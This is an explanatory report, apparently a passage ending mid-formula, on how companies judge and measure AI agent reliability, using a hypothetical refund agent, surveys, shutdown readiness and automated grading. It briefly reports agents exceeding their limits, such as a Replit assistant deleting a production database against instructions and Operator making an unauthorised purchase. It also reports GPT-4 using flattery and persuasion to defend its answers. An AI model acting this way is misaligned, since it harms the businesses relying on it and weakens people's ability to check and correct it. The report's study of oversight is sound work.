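# Trusting AI outputs in companies: checking correctness, measuring reliability and stopping a faulty system

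## What it means to trust an AI output at work

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to answer customers, write software, pay invoices and change records in live databases. Checking every output by hand would use up much of the labour the systems save, so companies eventually act on outputs that no employee has looked at. Trusting an AI system at work means being willing to do this. Whether that trust is justified depends on how often the system is right, how consistently it behaves and what the company can do when it goes wrong. A company can learn much about all three before it hands over the work.

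### Models and agents

An AI model is a mathematical function, usually a very large one, that turns an input such as a customer's message into an output such as a reply. Developers feed the model enormous numbers of examples, and a training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it, called weights, to reduce its mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, contrasts this with ordinary software engineering, in which programmers write out instructions. So when a customer complains about a refused refund, the company can't find a line of code that explains why the model refused it.

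A model by itself only produces output, which in business use is mostly text. An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as sending a payment or deleting a file. Software around the model, known as scaffolding, runs in a loop. It gives the model a goal and the relevant information, reads the output, carries out any action specified there, and feeds the result back for the next step. Memory carries details from one step to the next. Permissions are the actions the surrounding software lets the agent take and the data it lets the agent access, regardless of the model's output.

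Much depends on those permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber-security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a company that gives a software-update agent wide access to its file systems. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. Narrower permissions would have prevented it from deleting the logs, however the request was worded.

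Suppose a retailer uses an agent to handle 2,000 refund requests a day. For each request, the agent reads the customer's message and the order, compares them with the refund policy, issues a refund through the payment system if the policy allows one, and emails the customer. A wrong refund, such as one for an order that never qualified, costs the retailer $150 on average, including the follow-up. If 1% of requests end in a wrong refund, the retailer makes 20 wrong refunds a day and loses $3,000 a day, or about $1.1 million a year.

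The refund agent produces both answers and actions. A wrong answer does harm when someone believes it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes two cases: Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger inaccurate information about bereavement fares, and a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation, apparently generated by AI. In both cases, someone could in principle have checked the text before relying on it. A wrong action, however, has already happened by the time anyone can read about it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database although its instructions forbade this, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which made an unauthorised purchase without the user's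 confirmation.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The standard account of when people should rely on machines, *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), predates today's AI. It reviews research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers, and defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. Trust in this sense is a person's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the system, which is trustworthy for a task if relying on it for that task is warranted.

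Lee and See also distinguish trust from reliance, which is a behaviour. The two usually go together, but an operator may trust a machine and still have no time to switch it on. Conversely, a clerk with 400 refunds in the queue may approve whatever the agent proposes without trusting it. A high approval rate is therefore poor evidence that employees trust the system, and even weaker evidence that their trust would be justified.

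Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. (AI researchers also use "calibration" for the match between a system's stated confidence and its actual success rate.) Over-trust exceeds the system's capabilities and leads to misuse. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Trust that falls short of the system's capabilities leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' benefit. Lee and See called this distrust, and *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) notes that "under-trust" is the more recent name.

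Trusting the refund agent too much or too little costs the retailer money. If the staff trust it too much, they stop checking its decisions, and the 20 wrong refunds a day go unnoticed. If they trust it too little, they redo its work. Rechecking all 2,000 requests at three minutes each takes 100 hours of staff time every day, which cancels the benefit of having the agent.

A single level of trust for the whole system is usually too crude. Lee and See use the word "specificity" for the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment. The refund agent might handle simple returns well but make mistakes on orders that a customer paid for partly with a gift card. It might also work well until a software update and badly afterwards. Staff with well-calibrated trust would let the simple returns through, check the gift-card orders, and check everything more closely in the week after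 an update.

People's trust in a system can match its trustworthiness by luck. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) restates a stricter condition from automation research, that trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers typically test for this by making a system better or worse and measuring whether people's reliance changes. The retailer could ask whether its staff would check more of the agent's refunds if the agent's error rate doubled. They probably wouldn't if they trust the agent because its emails are fluent, since the emails would read just as well.

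Improving the system does not fix this by itself either. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) argues that if nobody understood a perfectly safe system, people would still either accept it blindly or reject it entirely. People need some evidence to judge how much to trust a system, and for a company that evidence has to cover more than one thing.

### Correctness, reliability and limiting the damage

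Lee and See's diagram of calibrated trust plots trust against the automation's capability, which it also labels "trustworthiness". Equating the two is too simple for an agent. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a highly capable system can be unreliable, while a less capable one can be highly reliable within its range. A company deciding whether to rely on an agent therefore needs answers to three questions.

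- Is this output right? This is correctness, which a company judges by a standard it has fixed beforehand, such as the written refund policy.
- Will the system go on behaving this way? This is reliability. A reliable system behaves consistently, withstands small changes, signals when it is likely to fail and keeps its failures mild.
- Can the company limit the damage when the system does fail? The answer lies mostly outside the model, in the agent's permissions and in the company's means of stopping it and reversing what it has done.

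One correct output from an AI agent doesn't show whether the agent will handle the next similar case correctly. Suppose a customer writes on Monday that a $60 kettle arrived broken. The agent finds the order, refunds $60 and sends a suitable email, and an auditor would approve every step. On Tuesday another customer reports the same fault in angrier words, and the agent refuses the refund. On Wednesday the payment system is slow to respond, so the agent tries again and refunds a third customer $60 twice.

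Suppose next that the retailer repairs both faults, and thousands of requests go through without trouble. Then an employee uploads a draft policy with a return period of 300 days instead of 30. The agent applies the draft as consistently as it applied the correct policy, but many of its refunds are now wrong. In the worst case, every request ends in a wrong refund. If requests arrive evenly around the clock, the retailer then loses about $12,500 an hour until somebody stops the agent, and the agent's earlier record doesn't affect how quickly that happens.

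A good way to stop the agent does little to answer the other two questions. A retailer that can halt it within a minute and recall the payments is well protected against the bad policy file, but hardly at all against 20 wrong refunds a day scattered among 2,000, because nobody sees a reason to stop the agent.

The pattern of errors matters as well as their number. Rabanser and colleagues observe that average accuracy does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. Suppose two refund agents each get 99% of requests right. One makes all its mistakes on gift-card orders, so the retailer can send those orders to a person. The other's mistakes could fall anywhere, so the retailer must either check many refunds or accept the loss. The percentage also gives a misspelt name in an email the same weight as $900 sent to a stranger.

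The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. An agent that moves money and reads customers' orders is at the limit of what this advice allows, and perhaps beyond it. The retailer could reasonably call $150 a small loss on one refund, but that argument is weaker for 2,000 requests a day, and it holds only if something stops a single fault from affecting all of them.

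The evidence a company gathers also goes out of date. Pan and colleagues argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a statement of the conditions of use, and evidence from the exact configuration in service. When a prompt, a policy, a tool or the model changes, the company has to retest the affected parts. The retailer controls only some of these changes because its suppliers make the rest.

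### The chain of suppliers

Few companies build an agent from scratch. A model developer trains the model. An agent builder adds the scaffolding, the tools and usually a set of templates. The deploying company, here the retailer, connects the product to its own orders, payments and customers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction between providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers.

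*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to trace relationships among several thousand organisations, and describes a network in which one firm often plays several roles. Its data record, for example, that IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one. An IBM client may therefore depend on a developer it has no contract with.

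*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and found that nearly all relied on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A fault or outage in one family can therefore affect many products at once.

The deploying company usually cannot look inside the model its agent runs on. Developers of closed models sell access over the internet. The agent's software sends text to the developer's computers and receives text back, while the weights stay with the developer. Some developers publish their weights for download, but this gives limited insight because even specialists understand the inner workings of models poorly. Staufer and colleagues describe a typical case, Breeze, an agent builder from the business-software company HubSpot. Breeze automatically selects one of OpenAI's models. The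 customer sets up the agent and its tool permissions but cannot inspect the model's behaviour. HubSpot cannot anticipate every way its customers will use the product.

Suppliers' documents fill only part of this gap. Of the 30 agents in the index, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, and only four had safety documentation for the agent itself rather than the model inside it. Staufer and colleagues counted only public information, so private test results may exist. Model developers have also become less open. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the index had also changed some indicators and added companies.

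More disclosure would not solve the whole problem. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a company may not know of risks that its suppliers have built in. A supplier may know of a risk and keep quiet, most likely for commercial reasons. It may not know that it has created one. Or the risk may come from the way several suppliers' parts work together, and appear only once the system is in use. Wednesday's double refund could easily be an example of the third. The agent builder's software sensibly repeats a request that gets no reply, and the retailer's payment system is sometimes slow, which is normal. Together they could cause the customer to receive $60 twice, though neither supplier's documentation would list a defect.

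For the same reason, the retailer cannot leave the whole matter to the model developer, however expert. *Regulating AI Agents* accepts that some safeguards work best in the model, such as those that keep an agent from reproducing sensitive training data. But a model developer cannot fully foresee risks that arise only in a particular combination of tools, settings and surroundings, so managing them has to continue during deployment. Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers who read only the model's documentation may be falsely reassured.

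Unlike its suppliers, the retailer has the actual requests, the orders behind them and the policy that determines which refunds are correct. It can run the complete agent on past cases without access to the model's weights, and it can decide how much money the agent may send before a person must approve the payment.

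## How business leaders judge AI systems today

Most of the evidence on how business leaders judge AI systems comes from surveys, many of them paid for by companies that sell AI software or advice. Respondents say how much they trust AI and what they believe their own company does with it. In a smaller number of experiments, researchers give managers or consultants a problem and an AI model, then record what the participants do with the model's advice.

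### How much leaders say they trust AI

In September 2026 the software company SAS published a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of them trusted generative AI, which produces text or images on request, while 66% trusted agentic AI, which takes actions. Yet nearly 90% said that agents played some part in their organisation's decisions.

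*Trustworthy practices boost companies' ROI in AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 97.2% of survey respondents have overruled the AI, though this would include a manager who did so only once. The most common reason was that the AI gave too little explanation, which respondents cited more than twice as often as a wrong output. Employees who can't check an answer have good reason to want an explanation, but whether the AI gives a fluent one doesn't determine whether the answer is correct.

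Leaders trust AI much less when asked about important work. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders in July 2025. Amazon Web Services and Workato, which sells automation software, sponsored the survey. *Only 6% of companies fully trust AI agents to handle core business processes* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% kept them to supervised or non-core work. Most (72%) still thought the benefits of agents outweighed the risks, but only 12% said their risk and governance controls were fully in place.

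The technology news site VentureBeat surveys companies on whether they let AI agents change production systems (the live systems that customers and staff use) when automated tests are the only check. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports the results for companies that use autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% of respondents said they already allowed some unreviewed changes or were building towards this within a year. In August the figure was 56%, with 32% already allowing them in specific low-risk cases and 24% planning to. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

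Only 140 people answered in August, and 16% of them had no autonomous agents, which leaves about 118. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and these were readers and panel members who chose to take part. July's respondents were a separate group, so the figures don't show that any particular company changed its policy. The share was about 67% in an earlier wave, which Machine Learning Times reprinted, then 75% and then 56%. These changes are probably partly due to chance.

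Some of the fall may still be real. People with the final say on AI purchases made up 53% of the August sample, up from 44% in July. In both months they reported more unreviewed changes than respondents as a whole, so the change in the sample should have raised the August figure. Among these buyers alone, the share fell from 88% to 61%.

### Agents that companies have withdrawn

In the August wave of VentureBeat's survey, 61% of respondents whose companies test AI systems before deployment said that a system had passed those tests and then failed in front of customers at least once in the previous 12 months. The figure doesn't measure how often tests miss a fault, because a company with one failure in 40 launches counts the same as a company whose only launch failed.

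A larger survey comes from Sinch, which sells messaging and other communications services to businesses. *New Sinch Data Reveals 74% of Enterprises Have Rolled Back AI Agents* (Carey, 2026) reports a sample of 2,527 senior decision-makers in 10 countries and six industries. Sinch asked whether a deployed agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure", and 74% of those with an agent in service said yes. According to Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026), 31% gave exposed customer data as the reason. Another 22% cited brand damage or hallucination, meaning a confident false statement by the model, and 16% said they could not tell what had gone wrong.

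The 74% covers only companies that had an agent live, though news reports often apply it to all enterprises. CX Dive reports that somewhat more than three in five of the companies surveyed had one live, so probably a little under half of all those surveyed had withdrawn one. The survey question also covers both going back to an earlier version for an afternoon and shutting an agent down permanently, without separating them.

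Among companies that described their own guardrails as fully mature, the figure was 81%. Sinch thinks the most likely explanation is that these companies monitor their systems better and so see faults that others miss. With the refund agent, for example, one retailer might watch its refund totals, notice the mistaken 300-day policy after an hour and take the agent offline, having lost about $12,500. It would answer yes to Sinch's question. Another retailer might never notice its 20 wrong refunds a day, lose $1.1 million over the year and answer no.

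The same figures could also mean that governance, as companies practise it, does not prevent failures. A company can have a policy, a committee and complete documentation and still let its agent read more customer data than the work requires. Remarks by Daniel Morris, a Sinch executive, support both explanations. CX Dive quotes him as saying that advanced organisations are "seeing failures sooner", while Carey quotes him as saying that the industry has assumed better governance leads to better outcomes, "[b]ut that's not enough".

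The gap may also be partly due to some companies having run more agents for longer, which gives them more chances to withdraw one. Sinch found that in financial services, each step up in guardrail maturity made a company twice as likely to be at the most advanced level of deployment. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know the number of faults per agent, how long each fault lasted and how many customers it reached. Asking only whether a company has ever withdrawn an agent doesn't provide these figures. Until somebody collects them, a company that says it has never withdrawn an agent should have to explain how it would have noticed a fault.

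Leaders' confidence was no better a guide. Nine in ten of Sinch's respondents were somewhat or very confident that their organisation was ready to deploy customer-facing agents at scale. Of these, 75% had been through at least one withdrawal, about the same share as among all respondents.

### Who can stop the system, and who answers for it

The professional association ISACA (2026) asked more than 3,400 people who work in IT audit, governance, security, privacy and related fields how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system because of a security incident. Of these, 56% did not know, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% thought it would take longer. ISACA reports that 21% of European respondents chose the option of half an hour or less, while 59% did not know. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* adds, from the full version of the poll, that 39% did not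 know whether their organisation had a documented shutdown process.

The 56% is not the share of companies that are unable to stop their systems, because an auditor who doesn't know the answer may work with an engineer who does. It is still a poor sign. ISACA's commentary on the full poll argues that an organisation is less resilient than it looks on paper if it can't quickly establish who may halt an AI process, under what conditions and how fast. The 60-minute limit is also long for some systems. In the refund agent's worst case, taking an hour instead of five minutes to halt it costs the retailer about $11,500 more.

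American Banker reported a more alarming figure for banks in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. The figure comes from a survey of 230 US banking professionals in the first half of 2026 by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and services. A kill switch lets an authorised person or an automatic rule halt a running system. Wolters Kluwer asked respondents in which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared. 34% chose kill-switch procedures and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators, a total of 72%.

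The headline adds these two groups together and equates "least prepared" with "lacking". A bank with a good switch would count towards the 72% if its other controls were even better, while a bank with no switch would be left out if the respondent considered some third area worse. The survey shows that many bankers regard stopping and reporting as weak points, but it can't show how many banks have no way to stop a model.

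Who is responsible for an AI system is as unclear as how to stop it. When ISACA asked who would ultimately answer for serious harm from an AI system, 28% of respondents named the board or executives, 18% the head of information or technology and 13% the head of information security, while one in five did not know.

The consultancy McKinsey found that organisations with a clear owner for AI scored higher on responsible AI practices. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) scores the practices of about 500 organisations, surveyed between December 2025 and January 2026, on four levels. The average was 2.3, up from 2.0 a year earlier. Organisations with clear ownership, particularly through a dedicated AI governance role or an audit and ethics team, averaged 2.6, while those with no clearly accountable function averaged 1.8. This doesn't prove that appointing an owner improves other practices.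 Governance is one of the five areas in the score, so a clear owner may raise it directly, and a company that takes responsible AI seriously will probably appoint an owner and do the other work as well.

### Why the surveys disagree

McKinsey also reports that only about 8% of organisations had an AI-related incident, compared with Sinch's 74% and VentureBeat's 61%. The figures differ because the three sources covered different companies and counted different events. Sinch included only companies with a customer-facing agent in service and counted any time the agent had been withdrawn. VentureBeat included companies that run tests before deployment and counted any failure that reached a customer. A company may well have withdrawn an agent or had a failure reach a customer without calling it an incident.

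The wording of questions about trust matters just as much. An earlier edition of the SAS survey, carried out by the research firm IDC, had 2,375 respondents, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Rising, but Trust Gap Limits Impact* (2025). SAS's *Trust in GenAI surges globally despite gaps in AI safeguards* (2025) reports that 33% of them expressed "complete trust" in agentic AI. The 66% reported in 2026 covers trust of any degree, so the two figures do not show that trust doubled in a year. By contrast, Harvard Business Review Analytic Services found in 2025 that only 6% of its respondents fully trusted AI agents to run core processes alone.

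In the 2025 SAS figures, complete trust was highest for generative AI, at 48%, and lowest for traditional AI, at 18%, although companies have used traditional AI for much longer. One would expect the reverse if stated trust followed track records. Respondents may have been judging how impressive or familiar a product felt.

Sponsors influence what a survey asks and which results they emphasise, even when respondents answer honestly. SAS says that organisations with the strongest practices for trustworthy AI were 15 times more likely to report a strong return on their AI projects, 62% against 4%. SAS sells software for managing data and AI, so it benefits from this result. The result also relies on companies' descriptions of themselves, and a company whose AI projects make money can more easily afford good governance. ISACA announces its poll results alongside its own AI courses and credentials.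 Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, reports that humans verify 69% of agents' decisions and concludes that monitoring makes this oversight effective.

In ISACA's poll, only 36% of respondents said that humans approve most AI-generated actions before they happen. This result and Dynatrace's may both be accurate, because Dynatrace estimates a share of decisions rather than respondents, and people can verify a decision afterwards without having approved it beforehand.

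Answers also depend on the respondent's job. The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* that for each of five kinds of AI, more than half said their teams' systems could act without routine review or complete whole processes with no human approval. She cautions that managers were describing their own teams, so the figures show what they believe is running. Some 45% also believed their people used AI output without checking it.

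A manager may know which control a policy requires but need an engineer to confirm that the software enforces it. The retailer can easily check for this gap by asking the head of customer service and the engineer who maintains the refund agent how large a refund the agent can send without approval, then looking up the actual setting. The setting determines what the agent can do, so if the manager's answer doesn't match it, managers' survey answers about other controls may be wrong too.

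### Experiments on managers' judgement

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can see what people do. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 300 managers and executives that *Harvard Business Review* published the same year. Each participant looked at a recent price chart for the chipmaker Nvidia and privately forecast the share price a month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to discuss the forecast with peers without using AI, or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Afterwards, everyone made a second forecast.

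Those who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the discussion group's proved more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

Participants were assigned to groups at random, so the $7 difference between the two shifts is good evidence that the kind of consultation changed their forecasts. The finding on accuracy is weaker because it depends on how one stock, Nvidia, moved in one month. If the price had climbed steeply, the optimistic forecasts would have looked more accurate. The decimals are an indirect measure, because participants might have copied a precise figure from ChatGPT. The version of ChatGPT in the experiment had no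 live market data, and no group used both ChatGPT and discussion, although a sensible company might do both.

Later research on the models makes the optimism less surprising. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) asked language models to forecast short-term returns from past returns and price charts. The models tended to assume that trends would continue, although individual shares' returns tend to reverse. Their forecasts were too optimistic and their ranges of likely outcomes too narrow. If an executive expected a rising share price to keep rising and asked such a model for a second opinion, the model could easily have repeated the mistake in more detail.

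A study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group suggests that questioning an AI model can fail as a check on its answers. Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* that the consultants used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts, about 60 per consultant, and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies. When a consultant probed an answer, GPT-4 typically gave more statistics to support it. After further questions, its replies contained apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. If the consultant persisted, the replies used a wider range of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport.

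The study documents what GPT-4 wrote under pressure, not how often people gave in. Downes, who writes about education and technology, objects that the model is old and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it had none, a model that defended its choice was doing what a good student might do. Both objections limit what a company can infer from the study about a current model.

The second objection applies less to an earlier, larger BCG experiment with 758 junior consultants. According to BCG, the business problem in that experiment had a right answer, and the researchers chose the problem knowing that GPT-4 was likely to mislead anyone who relied on it completely. Harvard's D3 research institute links the published paper to the risk of trusting polished output too much.

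The BCG studies give managers a practical reason to check an AI system's answers against sources outside the conversation. If a supervisor asks the refund agent whether it is sure about a $60 refund, the same model that made the decision writes the reply, and it may only defend that decision. The supervisor can instead check the order record and the written policy, which are independent of the model. Walsh reports that the researchers similarly recommend checking facts outside the chat and using a second AI system to criticise the first.

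### What leaders use as evidence

Before they buy or expand a system, leaders usually have some mix of demonstrations, vendors' claims, other companies' experience and their own pilot. A demonstration shows that the system can do the task at least once, on cases that somebody picked. If a vendor runs the refund agent on five requests, it has a 59% chance of getting all five right even if it is wrong on 10% of requests. At that error rate, it would make 200 wrong refunds a day in service and cost the retailer $30,000. IBM, which sells tools for building agents, warns that what works in a demonstration often fails in production.

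Vendors often cite a benchmark score, the share of a standard set of tasks that the system completed. The score is evidence that the system can do those tasks, but little evidence that it does them consistently. Princeton HAL, a research project that evaluates agents, found little progress on consistency even as agents became safer and better at estimating their own chances of success. The retailer should ask which model, tools and settings produced the score, and whether the tasks included anything like a partial refund on a gift card.

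Other companies can report faults that no vendor would advertise, such as a payment system that responds slowly and triggers double refunds. Their successes are harder to apply elsewhere, because their policies, customers and permissions differ, and some may have missed their own errors. Peers may be more useful as critics. In the Nvidia experiment, they improved one another's forecasts without special knowledge of the share.

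A pilot on the company's own requests is the best of these sources, because it tests the complete agent on the work it will do. Greg Carlucci, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CX Dive that companies can try out the questions customers are most likely to ask, but that some problems appear only once customers use the system. Staff will find more of these problems in a pilot with real customers, provided they check the results and don't just wait for complaints. Even then, a small pilot can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one request in 1,000, there is an 82% chance that it won't occur in a pilot of 200 requests. At 2,000 requests a day, the same fault would occur about twice daily, and if each case ended in a wrong refund, it would cost the retailer about $110,000 a year.

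## Measuring how often the outputs are correct

After a pilot, the retailer has several hundred refund decisions and must establish which of them were right. It has to define what counts as an error, draw a sample of cases, determine the correct answer for each one, grade the agent against those answers, and calculate how much chance could have affected the result. When an agent gets about 98% of its cases right, a mistake at any of these steps can easily double or halve the measured error rate.

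### Defining an error and its severity

Published error rates for the same kind of question differ widely, partly because researchers count different things. Several organisations tested chatbots on election questions before the US midterms of November 2026. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that 29% of responses to general prompts in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. Most of these were incomplete or unclear; 6% of responses were inaccurate and another 6% were outdated.

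Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports on a test of seven AI products commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that a Forum AI study found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections.

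None of these rates measures how often the retailer's agent mishandles a refund, but they show how much an error rate depends on what counts as an error. The retailer would probably count a refund that the policy forbids, a refusal of one that it allows, a wrong amount, and an email that misstates the decision. Pan and colleagues argue that the definition should also cover unacceptable processes, such as a privacy breach on the way to a correct result. They would count a system as successful when it detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and passes the case to a person. The retailer should still report those cases separately, because an agent that passed every request to a person would otherwise score 100%.

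Companies also need to grade errors by severity. Rabanser and colleagues weight violations of an agent's rules at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and keep the resulting safety score out of their overall average because averaging would hide rare but serious harm. With those weights, four misspelt names would count as much as one $900 payment to a stranger, so the retailer would do better to report the number of errors at each level. Errors involving money deserve particular attention because incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model in the simulated customer-service tasks they used.

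The cost of one error can understate the problem. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy allowed no applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

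That is a small sum, but Air Canada also spent months on correspondence and a legal case. Other customers with the same question could have received the same answer. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The chatbot's reply linked to the page that contradicted it, so a tester who asked this question and followed the link could have found the fault.

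In 2025, Deloitte Australia refunded part of its fee for a government report that contained invented references. Looking up each reference before delivery would have exposed the invented ones.

### Choosing the cases and fixing the answers

The retailer should draw its test cases at random from the log of real requests, over a period long enough to include a sale or a holiday. A sample of complaints would miss most of the $150 mistakes, because customers complain when the agent wrongly refuses them but rarely when they receive money they weren't owed.

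A random sample may contain too few cases of a rare type. If 5% of requests involve gift cards, 300 random cases include only about 15 of them. The retailer can instead test 150 gift-card requests and 150 others, as long as it weights each group's error rate by that group's share of all requests. Suppose it finds 12 errors among the gift-card requests (8%) and two among the rest (1.3%). The unweighted error rate is 14 in 300, or 4.7%, but the rate in service would be 5% of 8% plus 95% of 1.3%, or about 1.7%.

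For each case, the retailer needs the customer's message, along with the order and the policy as they stood that day. Two employees who know the policy should decide the case separately before they see what the agent did, so that a fluent email can't sway them, and then settle the disagreements that will arise. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, had nine graduate students watch recordings of AI agents operating phone apps and mark each run as a success or a failure. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time and discussed the other cases until they had a final label.

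Disagreements between supervisors are useful because they show where the policy is unclear. If two supervisors can't agree whether a kettle returned without its box qualifies for a refund, the retailer has to rewrite the policy before it can call the agent's decision right or wrong.

### Grading by people, rules and automated judges

Experts can grade almost anything, but slowly. At three minutes a case, two supervisors need 30 hours between them for 300 cases.

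When the right answer is a fact in a database, a short program can grade the output. For example, it can compare the amount the agent paid, the recipient and the number of payments with the answer key. It grades the same output the same way every time and costs almost nothing to run. Wang and colleagues regard such checkers as reliable for the tasks they cover, but engineers have to build one for each task. A program can also confirm that a cited document exists, but it can't easily check whether an email explains a refusal accurately.

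Companies increasingly use an automated judge, an AI model that grades another system's outputs. Wang and colleagues tested six judging methods with five models on 931 recorded runs. Depending on the method and model, the judge matched the final human labels between 76% and 91% of the time. A simple method that gave the model screenshots from the whole run did as well as more elaborate ones, but it was 2.4 to 7 percentage points less accurate when the model was given only the last screenshot. The retailer should therefore give its judge the order, the policy and the agent's actions as well as the final email.

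Automated judges do better with narrow questions. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests personalised phone agents, a judge agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of individual criteria. The retailer can ask the judge "Was the item within the return period?" and "Does the email state the amount paid?" instead of whether the agent handled the request well.

High agreement between two graders can be mostly due to chance when one verdict is much more common than the other. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares a rule with an automated judge, both checking whether the records of agents' runs supported their answers. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 records, but the rule accepted only 20.9% of the answers and the judge only 6.4%. Two graders accepting answers at random at those rates would have agreed about 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.09, where 0 means no more agreement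 than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

On the same scale, *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) found agreement of 0.84 to 0.92 between humans and automated judges that had grading notes, although it counted ambiguous cases as agreement. People sometimes agree less with each other. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), agreement among four experts searching long transcripts for fabricated values was only 0.40, while the automated judge's agreement with their majority vote was 0.71.

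Whether a judge tends to accept bad outputs or reject good ones also matters. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to check AI-written feedback on students' programs. Most models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with those two rates would be right about 91% of the time, compared with 92.5% for a judge that approved everything.

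Those models are now old, but some newer judges are still too lenient. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests responses against human-rights standards, three of the four judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses, while ChatGPT did the opposite. In *iOSWorld* (2026), one type of judge gave phone agents an average score of 0.83, while human graders gave 0.70. Wang and colleagues also found that one model was too strict and another too permissive on the same recordings. The retailer therefore can't assume that its judge is too lenient or too strict, and has to measure this on its own cases.

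Using several judges helps less than one might expect because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases that one specialised grading model had confidently got wrong. The median verdict of three language models matched the wrong answer in 73 of them. Jain and colleagues rejected any output that at least four of their 14 judges marked invalid. This caught 31% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19% under majority voting.

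### How far off the measured rate could be

Suppose the supervisors grade 300 randomly chosen requests and find six errors. The measured error rate is 2%, but another 300 requests might easily have contained three errors or ten. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible true rates. If the retailer repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

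For small percentages, the Wilson interval is a good choice. With p for the measured rate, n for the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

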